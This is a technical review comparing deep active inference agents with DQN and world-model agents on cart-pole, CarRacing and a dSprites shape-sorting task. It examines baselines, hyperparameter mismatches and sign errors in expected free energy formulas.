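Millidge tested the design on cart-pole, acrobot and lunar lander, giving the agent the state as numbers. The policy, transition and value networks each had 100 hidden units. The baselines were a Q-learning agent and an actor-critic agent of matching size and settings, with replay and target networks. The Q-learning agent, which the thesis calls deep Q-learning, was essentially DQN without the convolutional layers. It chose actions with probabilities based on their Q-values, much as the active inference agent did, rather than by the epsilon-greedy rule.

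Millidge ran each agent on cart-pole 20 times, with 15,000 episodes per run. The active inference agent's mean score reached the maximum of 500 by the end. The actor-critic agent scored lower, and the Q-learning agent lower still.

Millidge points out that the means are a little misleading. Most runs of every agent reached 500, while a few fell to almost 0, so a mean score mostly reflects how many runs failed. If 16 runs out of 20 score 500 and the other four score 10, the mean is 402, although no run scored close to that. Small differences in the number of failures are also weak evidence. If four of 20 runs failed for one agent and none for another, a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. The active inference agent's runs kept swinging between near-perfect scores and almost 0, so its mean can't have stayed at 500 for long.

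Millidge then removed parts of the agent. Without the information term, expected free energy was just negative reward, and the agent did about as well as before on this and the other two tasks. Without the entropy term, its performance dropped to about the level of the actor-critic agent, slightly above Q-learning. Millidge concluded that entropy was the main reason for the agent's success. Policies still collapsed with the entropy term, but it seemed to keep the collapses from becoming permanent.

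This shows that the agent needs the entropy term, but it doesn't fully explain the lead over Q-learning. Minimising the third term of the free energy drives the policy towards the probabilities *p*(*a*|*s*), and the Q-learning agent chose its actions by a similar formula. Both agents therefore had a source of randomness that faded only when one action looked much better than the other. The averaged target, or the delay with which a separate policy network follows the values, could also have helped, but the ablations didn't test either.

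The information term made little difference in Millidge's agent because it shrank too early. It came from the transition network's prediction errors, which fell to almost 0 long before the policy settled, while the reward stayed at 1 per step. By the time the agent had learned useful values, the term was too small to influence them. Millidge adds that random exploration may be enough for such simple tasks, and that errors in the bootstrapped values may have masked the term's effect.

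The term was also a rough version of the one in the theory. Champion and colleagues examined the published code and found that it was the sum of squared errors in predicting the next observation. They describe the agent as a mixture of two settings, because its expected free energy comes from the theory for hidden states, while its model is for states the agent observes directly.

In acrobot, the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum and loses a point for every step below the target height. Active inference outperformed both baselines, which Millidge again attributes to the entropy term. In lunar lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, active inference did about as well as Q-learning and actor-critic but worse than a plain policy gradient method, which learns from complete returns without bootstrapping. Bootstrapped estimates of expected free energy evidently have the same weaknesses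 as bootstrapped Q-values.

Millidge stabilised the value estimates with only the two most basic methods, replay and a target network, and described the work as more a demonstration than a "performance contest". The thesis's cart-pole curves cover five runs of 2,000 episodes, although its text still gives the earlier figures of 20 runs and 15,000 episodes. In these curves, the actor-critic agent learns faster at first, but active inference later overtakes it.

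### The 2020 comparison

Van der Himst and Lanillos ran each agent ten times for 5,000 episodes, in one version with the four state numbers as input and in another with images. They also ran an agent that acted at random. For the image version, they reduced the rendered screen from 400 by 600 pixels to a 37 by 85 colour image.

With state numbers as input, active inference clearly outperformed DQN, and its results varied less between runs. The curves closely resembled Millidge's. With images as input, the two agents performed about equally well. Both learned successful policies, though less successful than those learned from state numbers.

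The curves are heavily smoothed. Each point is 10% of the latest episode's score plus 90% of the previous point, so if an agent that has been scoring 500 scores 10, the curve only falls to 451. An agent can occasionally drop the pole and still look steady, so the smaller variation between runs doesn't mean the individual policies were stable.

Several settings also differed between the agents:

| | DQN, state numbers | Active inference, state numbers | DQN, images | Active inference, images |
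|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Learning rate of the value network | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Network that processes the images | none | none | trained with the Q-values | pre-trained as part of a VAE |

DQN therefore gave less weight to distant rewards when its input was state numbers. A reward 100 steps away counts for 13% of its value with a discount factor of 0.98, and for 37% with 0.99. This difference could matter when a cart drifts slowly towards the edge of the track.

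DQN's value network also had a learning rate ten times the active inference agent's 0.0001, which makes the short refresh period riskier. In the two-state example of divergence, refreshing the target network every 25 updates lets the weight grow 13-fold over 100 updates, compared with about twofold when it is refreshed every 100. Both agents refreshed every 25 steps, but the active inference agent's lower learning rate moves the weights roughly a tenth as far between refreshes, so its targets were steadier. The list of settings also omits DQN's exploration rate, although Millidge's results suggest that randomness in choosing actions is important here.

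A better-tuned DQN might still have lost. But van der Himst and Lanillos didn't test their agent with parts removed, so the settings, the entropy term and the averaged target all remain possible causes of the gap. DQN's results on cart-pole also vary a great deal between implementations, as the previous section showed.

The draw on images is more favourable to DQN than it looks, because the active inference agent had extra training. DQN's convolutional layers had the same design as those in the agent's VAE encoder, and their sizes imply that DQN also received four frames at a time. The main difference was how the layers learned. Van der Himst and Lanillos trained the VAE to reconstruct images before the test began, and the 5,000 episodes don't include that training. DQN had to learn visual features and how to balance the pole at the same time, with a learning rate a hundred times lower than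 it had used on state numbers.

The images also held back both agents. Van der Himst and Lanillos cropped them so that the cart stays in the centre until it comes near an edge. Over most of the track, the images show how the pole is leaning but little about where the cart is or how fast it is moving, even across four frames. This may be one reason why both agents did worse with images than with state numbers, and why the difference between them disappeared.

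### DQN's standing in 2020, and harder tasks

Van der Himst and Lanillos call deep Q-learning "a state-of-the-art deep reinforcement learning algorithm" and cite the 2013 DQN paper. That description was out of date by 2020, since Double DQN and Rainbow had improved on DQN. Cart-pole is so small that their improvements might not have changed the result, but beating the basic DQN there is weak evidence of how an agent compares with the state of the art in 2020.

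The most informative baseline would have been an entropy-regularised reinforcement learner. Soft actor-critic (SAC), from 2018, maximises both reward and the entropy of its policy, and according to Millidge's thesis it achieved state-of-the-art results among model-free methods for continuous control. A version adapted to cart-pole's two actions would have included the entropy term, which Millidge's ablations showed to be important, but not the information term or the transition network. If it had matched the active inference agent, the advantage over DQN would have come from entropy, which reinforcement learning methods already used.

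Van der Himst and Lanillos expected their agent to improve relative to DQN in more complex environments, where encoding the state of the world could matter more. A model is of little use in cart-pole. In *On Predictive planning and counterfactual learning in active inference* (2024), an agent that learned a direct mapping from states to actions outperformed other active inference agents, including planners, on CartPole-v1 because the task requires immediate corrections. The pole also starts upright, so the agent doesn't have to search for its goal.

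Harder images could favour either agent, though. A richer scene gives the VAE more to encode, but also more detail that is irrelevant to the task. Van der Himst and Lanillos acknowledge that every part of their agent depends on a good encoding, while DQN achieved the same performance without one. A later car racing test used more complex images.

There is better support for the idea that the information terms matter on harder tasks. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, trained an agent from scratch for ten episodes on each of four tasks in which it gets no useful feedback until it reaches the goal. In their version of cart-pole, the pole starts hanging down and the agent has to swing it up. The figures give the share of steps spent at the goal in the tenth episode, averaged over ten runs:

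| Task | With information terms | Without | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 89% | 89% | 5% |
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 3% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 32% |

Even in this harder form of cart-pole, the agent performed similarly with and without information terms. The pole is so light that random pushes swing it through the upright position in half of all episodes, so the agent finds the goal without looking for it. On the other three tasks, the agent without information terms did worse than random actions. When its model predicts no reward within the planning horizon, every plan scores the same, and the agent stays near where it started.

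Acrobot appears in both Millidge's experiments and those of Nuijten and de Vries, with opposite results for the information term. Millidge's agent trained for thousands of episodes, long enough to find the goal by chance, whereas Nuijten and de Vries allowed only ten. Their agent also plans at every step by simulating the consequences of its actions, and its information terms measure how uncertain its model is. In Millidge's agent, the term was a prediction error that affected the policy only through a bootstrapped value. Information-seeking can therefore make a large difference when experience is scarce and rewards are hard to find, but this evidence comes from an agent that plans with its model, unlike Millidge's agent, which beat DQN on cart-pole.

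## Car racing: DQN against a world model and an active inference agent

Van der Himst and Lanillos expected active inference to do better against DQN in more complex environments than cart-pole. Van Hoeffelen and Lanillos (2021), in *Deep Active Inference for Pixel-Based Discrete Control*, tested nearly the same design on a driving game, and the two agents again scored about the same, with 515 points for DQN and 494 for active inference. A world-model agent had scored 906 on this game in 2018, but DQN's published scores range from about 50 to 907, so the result of any comparison depends heavily on which DQN the researchers used.

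### The task, and what DQN loses by discretising it

CarRacing-v0, which Oleg Klimov wrote for OpenAI's Gym test environments, shows a car from above in colour images of 96 by 96 pixels. The game generates a new track for every episode, so an agent can't memorise a route. At each step the agent sets three continuous controls: the steering, from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the accelerator and brake, each from 0 to 1. It earns 1000/*N* points for every new road tile it drives over, where *N* is the number of tiles in the track, and loses 0.1 points per frame. Driving far off the track costs 100 points and ends the episode. For example, a car that finishes in 732 frames scores 1000 − 0.1 × 732 = 926.8, according to a comment in the source code, *car racing*.

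The task counts as solved when an agent averages 900 points over 100 consecutive episodes. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and a car that uses all of them loses 100 points. That car scores 900 if it visits every tile and 850 if it misses 5% of them. To average 900, an agent has to complete nearly every lap, usually with time to spare.

DQN needs a finite list of actions, so van Hoeffelen and Lanillos gave both of their agents 11: doing nothing, four steering positions, three accelerator positions and three brake positions. None of these combines steering with a pedal, so the car coasts whenever it turns. Allowing every combination would give 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 actions, and the agent would need far more experience to learn the value of each. Having more actions also increases DQN's tendency to overestimate their values.

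In this game the loss of control is probably small. The car can alternate between steering and accelerating from one step to the next, and the source code describes on/off controls as fine. Gym's official documentation, *Car Racing*, tells human players not to accelerate and turn at the same time, because the car has powerful rear-wheel drive. Later versions of the game include a built-in option with five discrete actions. *Solving Car Racing with Proximal Policy Optimisation*, a write-up of an agent that learns a policy directly, also settled on five actions and found that they worked very well.

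### The 2018 world-model agent

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, divided their agent into a part that compresses images, a part that predicts, and a part that drives. They trained these one after another:

1. A car with random controls drove 10,000 episodes, and the program recorded the images and actions.
2. A VAE learned to compress each image into a code *z* of 32 numbers. The images were in colour and reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers.
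3. A recurrent network learned to predict the next code from the current code and action. Such a network carries a hidden state *h*, here 256 numbers, from one step to the next, so its predictions can draw on everything it has seen in the episode. It predicts a probability distribution, a mixture of five bell curves, because several different images may follow.
4. A linear controller computed the three controls from *z* and *h*:

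$$a = W\,[z\;\;h] + b$$

5. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES adjusted the controller's weights. In each generation it drew 64 sets of weights at random, let each one drive 16 episodes, and shifted the distribution it drew from towards the sets with the highest average scores.

The controller has 32 + 256 = 288 inputs and three outputs, so it needs 3 × 288 weights and three constants, 867 numbers in all. The VAE and the recurrent network together have about 4.8 million weights, but they are trained without the reward. This division kept the evolutionary search small enough for CMA-ES, which works well only for up to a few thousand weights.

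The agent chooses each action in a single pass through its three parts, without using its model of the game to plan. Ha and Schmidhuber gave the controller the hidden state because they expected the information used to predict the next image to also help with driving.

With only the VAE's code as input, the controller averaged 632 ± 251 over 100 episodes. The car wobbled and missed sharp corners. Adding a hidden layer of 40 units raised the score to 788 ± 141. The full agent, whose controller also received the recurrent network's hidden state but had no extra layer, reached 906 ± 21 and solved the task. Its controller had fewer weights than the one with the hidden layer (867 compared with 1,443), so the improvement came from the additional input.

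This agent first averaged a score of 900 after 1,800 generations, or 64 × 16 × 1,800 = 1.84 million episodes. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, so training took up to 1.8 billion steps, compared with 50 million for DQN's full training on an Atari game. The world model mainly supplied good inputs to a very small controller, which then learned by trial and error in the real game, so it did not provide the sample efficiency that world models often do.

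### Whether the driver needs accurate predictions

Later experiments suggest that the agent benefited more from the recurrent network's memory than from its predictions. Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan (2018), in *Reproducing "World Models"*, rebuilt the agent and tested it with a trained recurrent network and with one that kept its random initial weights. The trained version scored 860 ± 120 and the untrained one 870 ± 120.

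Their explanation is that a single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving. Even a random recurrent network mixes earlier codes into its hidden state, and the controller can learn to extract the speed from that mixture. Their scores stayed below 906, which they attribute to a lighter evolutionary search, so training the network might help reach the highest scores.

DQN gets the same kind of information from its stack of frames. The controller that scored 632 was at a disadvantage to DQN here because it received only one image at a time. A controller given the codes of the last four images would have been a better test of what the recurrent network added, but Ha and Schmidhuber don't report one.

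The visual part does need some training. Risi and Stanley (2019), in *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, kept the agent's three-part structure but evolved all three parts together using only the driving score, without rewarding the VAE for reconstructing images or the recurrent network for predicting them. The best agent scored 888 ± 66 after 1,000 generations and 903 ± 72 after another 200 with smaller mutations. When Risi and Stanley evolved only the controller and left the other two parts random, the agent never learned to drive. Together with Tallec and colleagues' result, this suggests that a random memory is good enough if the image codes are useful, and that the driving score alone can produce useful codes.

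In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) gave their agent the real image code at each step with some probability, and otherwise a code generated by its own model. They trained both the model and the policy only to increase the score. The agent could still drive round the track when it saw 30% of the frames. Its model learned to predict small movements of the car and upcoming bends, but tended to ignore the car's forward motion when no bend was in view. It sometimes predicted a bend that wasn't there, until the next real image corrected it.

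In all of these experiments the agent regularly saw the real road, so errors in the model had little time to accumulate. The model's accuracy matters much more if an agent trains entirely inside it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent this way in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the conference version of their paper, for a game in which the player dodges fireballs. With the randomness of the model's predictions set very low, the agent survived for 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 steps of random play. Risi and Stanley explain that the model's monsters never shoot at this setting, so the agent had no fireballs to dodge. With more randomness, the agent survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. Dreamer, a later world-model agent in the Atari comparisons, also learns from imagined experience.

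### The origin of DQN's score of 343

The results table in *World Models* lists a DQN score of 343 ± 18, 563 points below the full agent. Ha and Schmidhuber took this score from an online write-up that Luc Prieur published in 2017 rather than running DQN themselves. *World Models* gives none of the DQN's settings, such as the input, the list of actions or the length of training.

A student report by Ramesh and Mourya, *Reinforcement Learning using the CarRacing-v0 environment from OpenAI Gym*, gives indirect evidence about the design of Prieur's agent. Ramesh and Mourya write that after reading Prieur's work they decided to use a smaller network with more carefully chosen features. They fed grey patches from around the car and the track into a fully connected network with 11 actions, which scored 211. If Prieur's agent, which scored 343, had a similar design, it was quite unlike the convolutional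 DQN of 2015.

The spread of 18 is also hard to interpret. Van Hoeffelen and Lanillos's DQN varied by 162 points between episodes, and other agents with middling scores varied about as much or more. The 18 may be the standard error of an average over many episodes, since a spread of 162 over 100 episodes would give a standard error of 16.

A much better DQN appeared within months of *World Models*. Gerber, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *RL-2018*, describe a three-layer DQN that averaged over 900 points. They trained it with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, and with a curriculum, which usually means starting with easier situations. OpenAI's *Leaderboard* lists the agent's score as 907 ± 24 and the number of episodes it needed to solve the task as 900. Risi and Stanley credit the same team with 893 ± 41. Either score almost eliminates the world model's 563-point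 lead, and the DQN appears to have needed about a two-thousandth as many episodes as the world model.

Anyone can edit the leaderboard, so its entries should be treated with some caution. It includes a warning about another agent, listed with a score of 901. That agent's developer had added points back when the car died during training and left this adjustment in place for the final evaluation. The agent scored 820 on a retest. Even if the DQN with dropout lost as many points on a retest, it would still score more than twice what *World Models* reports for DQN.

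### The active inference agent

Van Hoeffelen and Lanillos used the same kinds of networks as in the cart-pole study and again used the reward in place of the agent's preferences. They removed the strip of instruments at the bottom of each image, which shows readings such as the car's speed and steering position. They then converted the rest to greyscale, shrank it to 42 by 42 pixels and stacked eight images. Both agents trained for 1,000 episodes.

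The two agents' settings matched more closely than in the cart-pole study. Both agents had a discount factor of 0.99, a learning rate of 0.00001 for the value network, batches of 250 transitions, and a target network refreshed every 50 steps. DQN's replay memory could hold 300,000 transitions, while the other agent's could hold 100,000.

The active inference agent again had a head start in learning visual features. Van Hoeffelen and Lanillos pre-trained its VAE on 10,000 steps of human driving and froze it before the agent began to learn, whereas DQN had to learn its features from its own driving. Those 10,000 steps are only about 1% of a full training run, but a human driver stays on the road and takes the corners, which an untrained agent hardly ever does. Without pre-training, the active inference agent rarely showed any sign of understanding the task.

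A frozen VAE also has a drawback, because the reward can't influence what its code preserves. Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that their VAE failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered for driving.

In the final test over 100 episodes, DQN scored 515 ± 162 and active inference 494 ± 241. The 21-point gap is small compared with each agent's variation between episodes. The larger difference was in reliability, since active inference learned to drive in only six of ten runs, though the paper gives no count of failed runs for DQN. The published learning curve for active inference averages only the successful runs, and the paper doesn't specify which of them produced the 494. If 494 is typical of the six and the other four scored about 0, the average over all ten would be about 296.

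Van Hoeffelen and Lanillos acknowledge that their agent scores well below the 2018 world model. They note that their agent's transition network has no memory and looks only one step ahead, and that using the reward in place of surprise may have removed the agent's tendency to explore. Their table includes Risi and Stanley's score of 903 but omits the DQN score of 893 that Risi and Stanley report in their own table, so readers could easily conclude that DQN can reach only about 515 on this task.

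Their DQN also differed from the 2015 agent in ways that may have held it back. After each of its first two convolutions, the network kept only the largest value in every 2 by 2 block, and the third convolution reduced what remained to a single position. This shrinks the image quickly but may blur the exact position of the road's edge. The agent also began with only a 15% chance of choosing a random action, compared with 100% for the 2015 agent.

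*Learning Generative State Space Models for Active Inference* (Çatal, Wauthier and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches under less equal conditions. According to van Hoeffelen and Lanillos, the paper's active inference agent learned car racing from a handful of human demonstrations, while DQN had to explore the game on its own. DQN needed much more interaction before it began to earn rewards. One would expect this of any agent that starts without demonstrations, so the result is weak evidence about active inference.

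The comparison would have been fairer if DQN's replay memory had included the demonstrations, since an off-policy agent can learn from someone else's driving. *Advanced topics in Artificial Intelligence*, a student project at École polytechnique, used human play to train a DQN through imitation learning and reported an average score of 814.

### Why DQN's scores differ so much

The table shows how widely DQN agents on CarRacing-v0 differ. It includes a plain DQN from the code repository *rl car racing*. A dash means the source cited above doesn't give the setting.

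| DQN agent | Input | Actions | Training episodes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and Mourya, first attempt | shrunken screen | 4 | 800 to 1,000 | 50 at best |
| Ramesh and Mourya, second attempt | grey patches | 11 | 570 | 211 |
| Prieur | – | – | – | 343 |
| Van Hoeffelen and Lanillos | 8 grey images, 42 × 42 | 11 | 1,000 | 515 |
| *rl car racing* | 4 grey images, 84 × 84 | 5 | 2,000 | 703 |
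| Gerber and colleagues | – | – | 900 | 907 |

The agent that scored 703 used input similar to the 2015 DQN's. Its images had four times as many pixels as those of van Hoeffelen and Lanillos's agent, it chose between fewer than half as many actions, and it trained for twice as long. Any of these differences could account for much of the 188-point gap, and nobody has varied them one at a time. Van Hoeffelen and Lanillos note that better image processing has improved other DQN agents by more than 50%.

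Longer training helps some agents. Li (2019), in *Challenging On Car Racing Problem from OpenAI gym*, compared Double DQN with a small network trained by evolution. The evolved network improved faster, but Double DQN scored higher after many episodes. Training time can't explain all the differences in score, though, because the best DQN in the table needed fewer episodes than the one that scored 515.

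Some low scores reflect mistakes in the implementation more than they reflect Q-learning itself. Ramesh and Mourya acknowledge bugs in the training loop of their first agent. Its replay memory held only 10,000 steps, about ten full episodes, so it quickly lost older experience. The action they call "do nothing" actually applied the brake at 80%, so the car could not coast.

Newer results are hard to add to the table because the game and the standard for solving it have changed. *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024) counts the game as solved at an average score of 800. An undated forum post, *[Open Source] avg 800+ DQN agent on Car-Racing v3 Random Environment*, reports 832 ± 109 for a DQN with double and dueling networks, prioritised replay and several other additions. That agent played a later version of the game with randomised visual conditions, so its score isn't directly comparable with 907.

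*Visual Reinforcement Learning on CarRacing v0 (test)*, a page on the benchmark site Wizwand, lists January 2026 scores of 619 for COVR, which uses a vision-language model to help an agent learn from images, and 287 for soft actor-critic. The page doesn't give the amount of training. Both scores are far below what Gerber and colleagues reported for a DQN in 2018, so they may come from much shorter runs or a harder set-up. COVR's lead over the other methods on the list therefore doesn't make it the best method for this task.

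## Sorting shapes: DQN against agents built up part by part

Researchers compared DQN with complete active inference agents on cart-pole and car racing, so it was hard to tell from the scores which parts helped. In 2023, Champion and colleagues instead started from a VAE and added one network at a time until they had a full active inference agent. They tested each stage on a shape-sorting task that DQN could solve. An agent with a world model could also solve it when it maximised only reward, but with the information term that is supposed to make active inference agents explore, it chose "down" almost every time.

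### The task and its first agent

The images come from dSprites, a dataset for studying what VAEs learn. Each image shows one square, ellipse or heart with its own size, orientation and position. The agent can move the shape up, down, left or right, eight positions at a time. It has to take squares to the bottom-left corner, and ellipses and hearts to the bottom-right corner.

A trial ends when the shape crosses the bottom edge. The reward is highest at the correct corner, falls steadily to 0 in the middle, and is negative on the other side. If the shape hasn't crossed after 50 moves, the trial ends with a reward of −1. There is no official pass mark, so "solving" the task means reliably choosing the correct corner. A single image shows both the shape and its position, so an agent gains little from a longer memory. Rewards come only at the end of a trial, whereas cart-pole gives one at every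 step.

*Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (Fountas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task with an agent that plans by tree search. The agent uses its transition network to predict the result of an action, computes the expected free energy of that result, and passes the value back to the earlier actions on that branch. It then extends the tree again, favouring branches with low expected free energy but giving a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. A faster "habitual" network helps determine which actions get the bonus. Finally, the agent picks an action with probability proportional to how often the search visited it.

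Fountas and colleagues' agent collected similar rewards with and without the information terms, though it explored more with them. They didn't compare the agent with DQN. They acknowledge that the full expected free energy may have no advantage over simple reward-seeking when the goal is to maximise reward.

### Adding one network at a time

Champion and colleagues trained each agent for 500,000 steps, with one update from a replay memory after each step.

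| Agent | Networks | Way of acting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | encoder, decoder | random | about −7,000 in total |
| Hidden Markov model | + transition | random | about −7,000 in total |
| Critic agent, reward only | + critic | epsilon-greedy or best action | solved |
| Critic agent, reward only | same | sampling | failed |
| Critic agent with an information term | same | all three rules | failed |
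| Full agent, reward only | + policy | sampling | no better than random |
| DQN | Q-network | usual rule | about 50,000 in total |

The totals include rewards earned during learning. A random agent averages 0 on trials in which it crosses the bottom edge, so a total of −7,000 implies that about 7,000 trials timed out, taking 350,000 of the steps. If the reward for the correct corner is 1, DQN must have completed at least 50,000 trials, averaging ten moves or fewer.

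The VAE learned to reconstruct the images, and the hidden Markov model also learned to predict how they change after each action. The third agent adds a critic that estimates the expected free energy of each action, using a bootstrapped target and a target network. Without an information term, the critic works like DQN's Q-network but takes the VAE's code as input instead of the image. This agent is therefore close to DQN with a world model attached, but it never uses the model to look ahead.

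Champion and colleagues tried three ways of choosing actions: always taking the best one, epsilon-greedy, and sampling with probabilities based on the critic's values. Epsilon-greedy worked best, because an agent that always takes the best action explores too little at first. Sampling failed even for the reward-maximising agent, possibly because the critic's values were too close together. If four actions have values of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, sampling with a precision of 1 picks the best one only 28% of the time. With a precision of 12, as in the image version of cart-pole, it would pick the best one 59% of the time.

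The full agent adds a separate policy network. Champion and colleagues tested it with five definitions of expected free energy and the three action rules. Most of the 15 combinations crashed because their free energy became undefined. The only one that did not fail maximised reward and sampled its actions, and it scored no better than random play. These failures show that the implementation was fragile, but they are weak evidence about active inference in general.

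DQN's ranking also changed between two versions of the study. In the 2023 version, DQN earned more reward than any critic agent. In Champion and colleagues' revised 2024 version, the reward-maximising critic agent with epsilon-greedy exploration outperformed DQN, as well as PPO and A2C, two methods that learn a policy directly. The 2023 study used its own implementation of DQN, while the revised one used a standard library with default settings that were not tuned for this task. The critic agent's lead may therefore reflect a weaker baseline as much as any benefit from its world model.

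### Why the agent kept choosing "down"

In the main definition of expected free energy, the information term is the divergence between the transition network's forecast and the encoder's belief given the next image. Minimising it favours actions whose results the agent can predict. If the agent often chooses one action, its transition network trains more on that action's results, so the divergence shrinks and the agent favours the action even more.

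To check this, Champion and colleagues fed 5,000 pairs of states and actions through the transition network. The forecasts for the agent with the information term were confident only for "down", and the entropy of that agent's preferences over actions quickly fell to 0. The reward-maximising agent's entropy stayed above 1.2, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four actions, and the agent kept using "left" and "right".

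The rewards explain why the agent settled on "down" over other actions. An agent that always moves down crosses the bottom edge wherever the shape happens to be, and receives an average reward of 0. Repeating any other action ends in a timeout and a reward of −1.

Champion and colleagues trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 steps and then added between 1% and 50% of the information term. With even 1%, the agents collected far less reward. One possible reason is that the divergence has no upper limit. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, it is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². If σ is 0.01 and the means differ by 0.1, the divergence is 50 for each number in the code, and 1% of that is 0.5. The reward-maximising agent's forecasts had very small variances, so even modest errors could have produced large penalties.

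The 2024 version tests the opposite adjustment, a larger weight ψ on the reward. The critic struggled to predict such large values, so Champion and colleagues also tried one with more layers. The scores appear to be average rewards per trial, with a maximum of 1:

| Reward weight ψ | Reward only | With information term | Reward only, deeper critic | With information term, deeper critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
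| 1 | 0.99 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The score of −0.02 is about what an agent would earn by always moving down. With a weight of 1,000 or more and the deeper critic, the agent with the information term almost matches the reward-maximising one. This suggests that the rest of the implementation works, but that the agent succeeds because the reward far outweighs the information term.

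### The sign of the information term

An agent that seeks information should prefer actions that are likely to change its beliefs. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, give the standard form as:

$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{F(o|a)}\, D_{KL}\left[F(s|o,a)\,\|\,F(s|a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{F(o|a)}\left[\ln T(o|a)\right]$$

*F* is the agent's forecast and *T* describes what it wants to observe. The first term compares the agent's belief about the state after an observation with its belief before it, and subtracts the expected difference. Since the agent minimises *G*, it favours informative actions. The critic agent uses this instead:

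$$G(a) = D_{KL}\left[P(s'|s,a)\,\|\,Q(s')\right] - \psi r$$

Here *P* is the forecast and *Q* is the belief after the next image. The divergence now has a plus sign, and the forecast is its first argument.

Suppose the agent can choose between "down" and "left". It knows exactly what "down" will do, so the next image won't change its belief, and the expected reward is 0. For "left", it gives two possible states a probability of 0.5 each. The next image will raise one state's probability to 0.9 and lower the other's to 0.1, and each state is equally likely to be the one raised. The expected reward is 0.2, and ψ is 1.

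| Action | Expected reward | Expected information gain | Divergence with the forecast first | *G*, standard form | *G*, critic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.51 | −0.57 | 0.31 |

With the standard form, the agent chooses "left", which promises both more reward and more information. With the critic agent's formula, it chooses "down".

The plus sign comes from an approximation in the derivation. Champion and colleagues correctly start from an average of ln(forecast/belief after the image). For "left", this logarithm is ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for the more likely state and ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for the other. Weighted by the belief after the image, the average is 0.9 × (−0.59) + 0.1 × 1.61 = −0.37, which is the information gain with a minus sign. But the approximation treats that belief as fixed and averages over the forecast instead, which gives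 0.5 × (−0.59) + 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.51, so the term becomes a penalty.

The other four definitions don't settle whether a correct information term would have helped. One drops the term altogether, and two others also penalise informative actions. Only one has the right sign:

$$G(a) = H[Q(s')] - H[P(s'|s,a)] - \psi r$$

*H* is entropy, so this formula favours actions whose results are uncertain beforehand and clear afterwards. With epsilon-greedy exploration, that agent's free energy became undefined after about 270,000 steps. Champion and colleagues don't explain why, but the entropy of a bell curve has no upper limit, so the agent may have sought out ever more uncertain forecasts. The study therefore provides strong evidence against the positive divergence but very little against seeking information. A planning agent from 2026 needs its information terms on some tasks.

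The problem extends beyond this agent. Millidge's formula, as Champion and colleagues reproduce it, also adds the divergence with the forecast first. The 2020 cart-pole agent adopted this design, and its printed target has the same plus sign. The 2021 car racing agent was nearly the same, so it probably shared the problem. These agents could still learn because cart-pole and car racing give frequent rewards, and in Millidge's agent the information term soon shrank to almost nothing. In shape sorting, the agent can go many steps without a reward, so the divergence determines its choices.

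In their paper, Fountas and colleagues subtract the information gain, but their published code adds the part of it that concerns hidden states. One of them told Champion and colleagues that this code differs from the code used for the experiments, so it isn't clear which sign produced the published results. The published code also multiplies the reward term by ten, which may have reduced the effect of the opposite sign.

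Correcting the sign may not be enough if the agent mixes probabilities from different models. Suppose its forecast gives two states probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but it interprets the next image using a separate prior of 0.1 and 0.9. If the image is uninformative, the information gain should be 0. The mixed formula gives −1.76, so the agent would avoid the action. Champion and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with small tables of probabilities. The standard form above prevents this error by computing both beliefs from the same forecast.

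The signs elsewhere in the study are also hard to interpret. In the 2023 version, the critic estimates a cost, yet the printed rule picks the action with the highest estimated cost. An agent that followed this rule would have minimised its reward, so the code that solved the task must have differed from the formulas. The 2024 version corrects this rule, but its printed learning target still uses the highest cost in the next state, which is the cost of the worst action.

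### Comparing what the networks learned

The hidden Markov model, which acted at random, predicted sequences of images very well. The reward-maximising critic agent solved the task but predicted the images less accurately. It mostly saw what happened on the way to the correct corners, whereas random play produced more varied data. Such errors need not matter for an agent that never plans with its model.

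In the 2023 version, Champion and colleagues also compared the features inside the networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA). They showed two networks the same 5,000 examples and recorded the outputs of one layer in each. This produces two tables, *x* and *y*, with one row per example and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's mean, they computed:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (x_i \cdot y_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (x_i \cdot x_j)^2 \;\sum_{i,j} (y_i \cdot y_j)^2}}$$

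Here $x_i$ is column *i* of the first table and $y_j$ is column *j* of the second. The dot means multiplying two columns entry by entry and adding the products. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is high if examples that produce similar outputs in one layer also do so in the other. For layers with one unit each, CKA is the squared correlation. If one unit outputs 1, 2 and 3 for three images and another outputs 10, 20 and 30, CKA is 1. If the second outputs 10, 30 and 20, CKA is 0.25. The measure doesn't depend on the order of the units, so it can compare networks that have the same features in different units.

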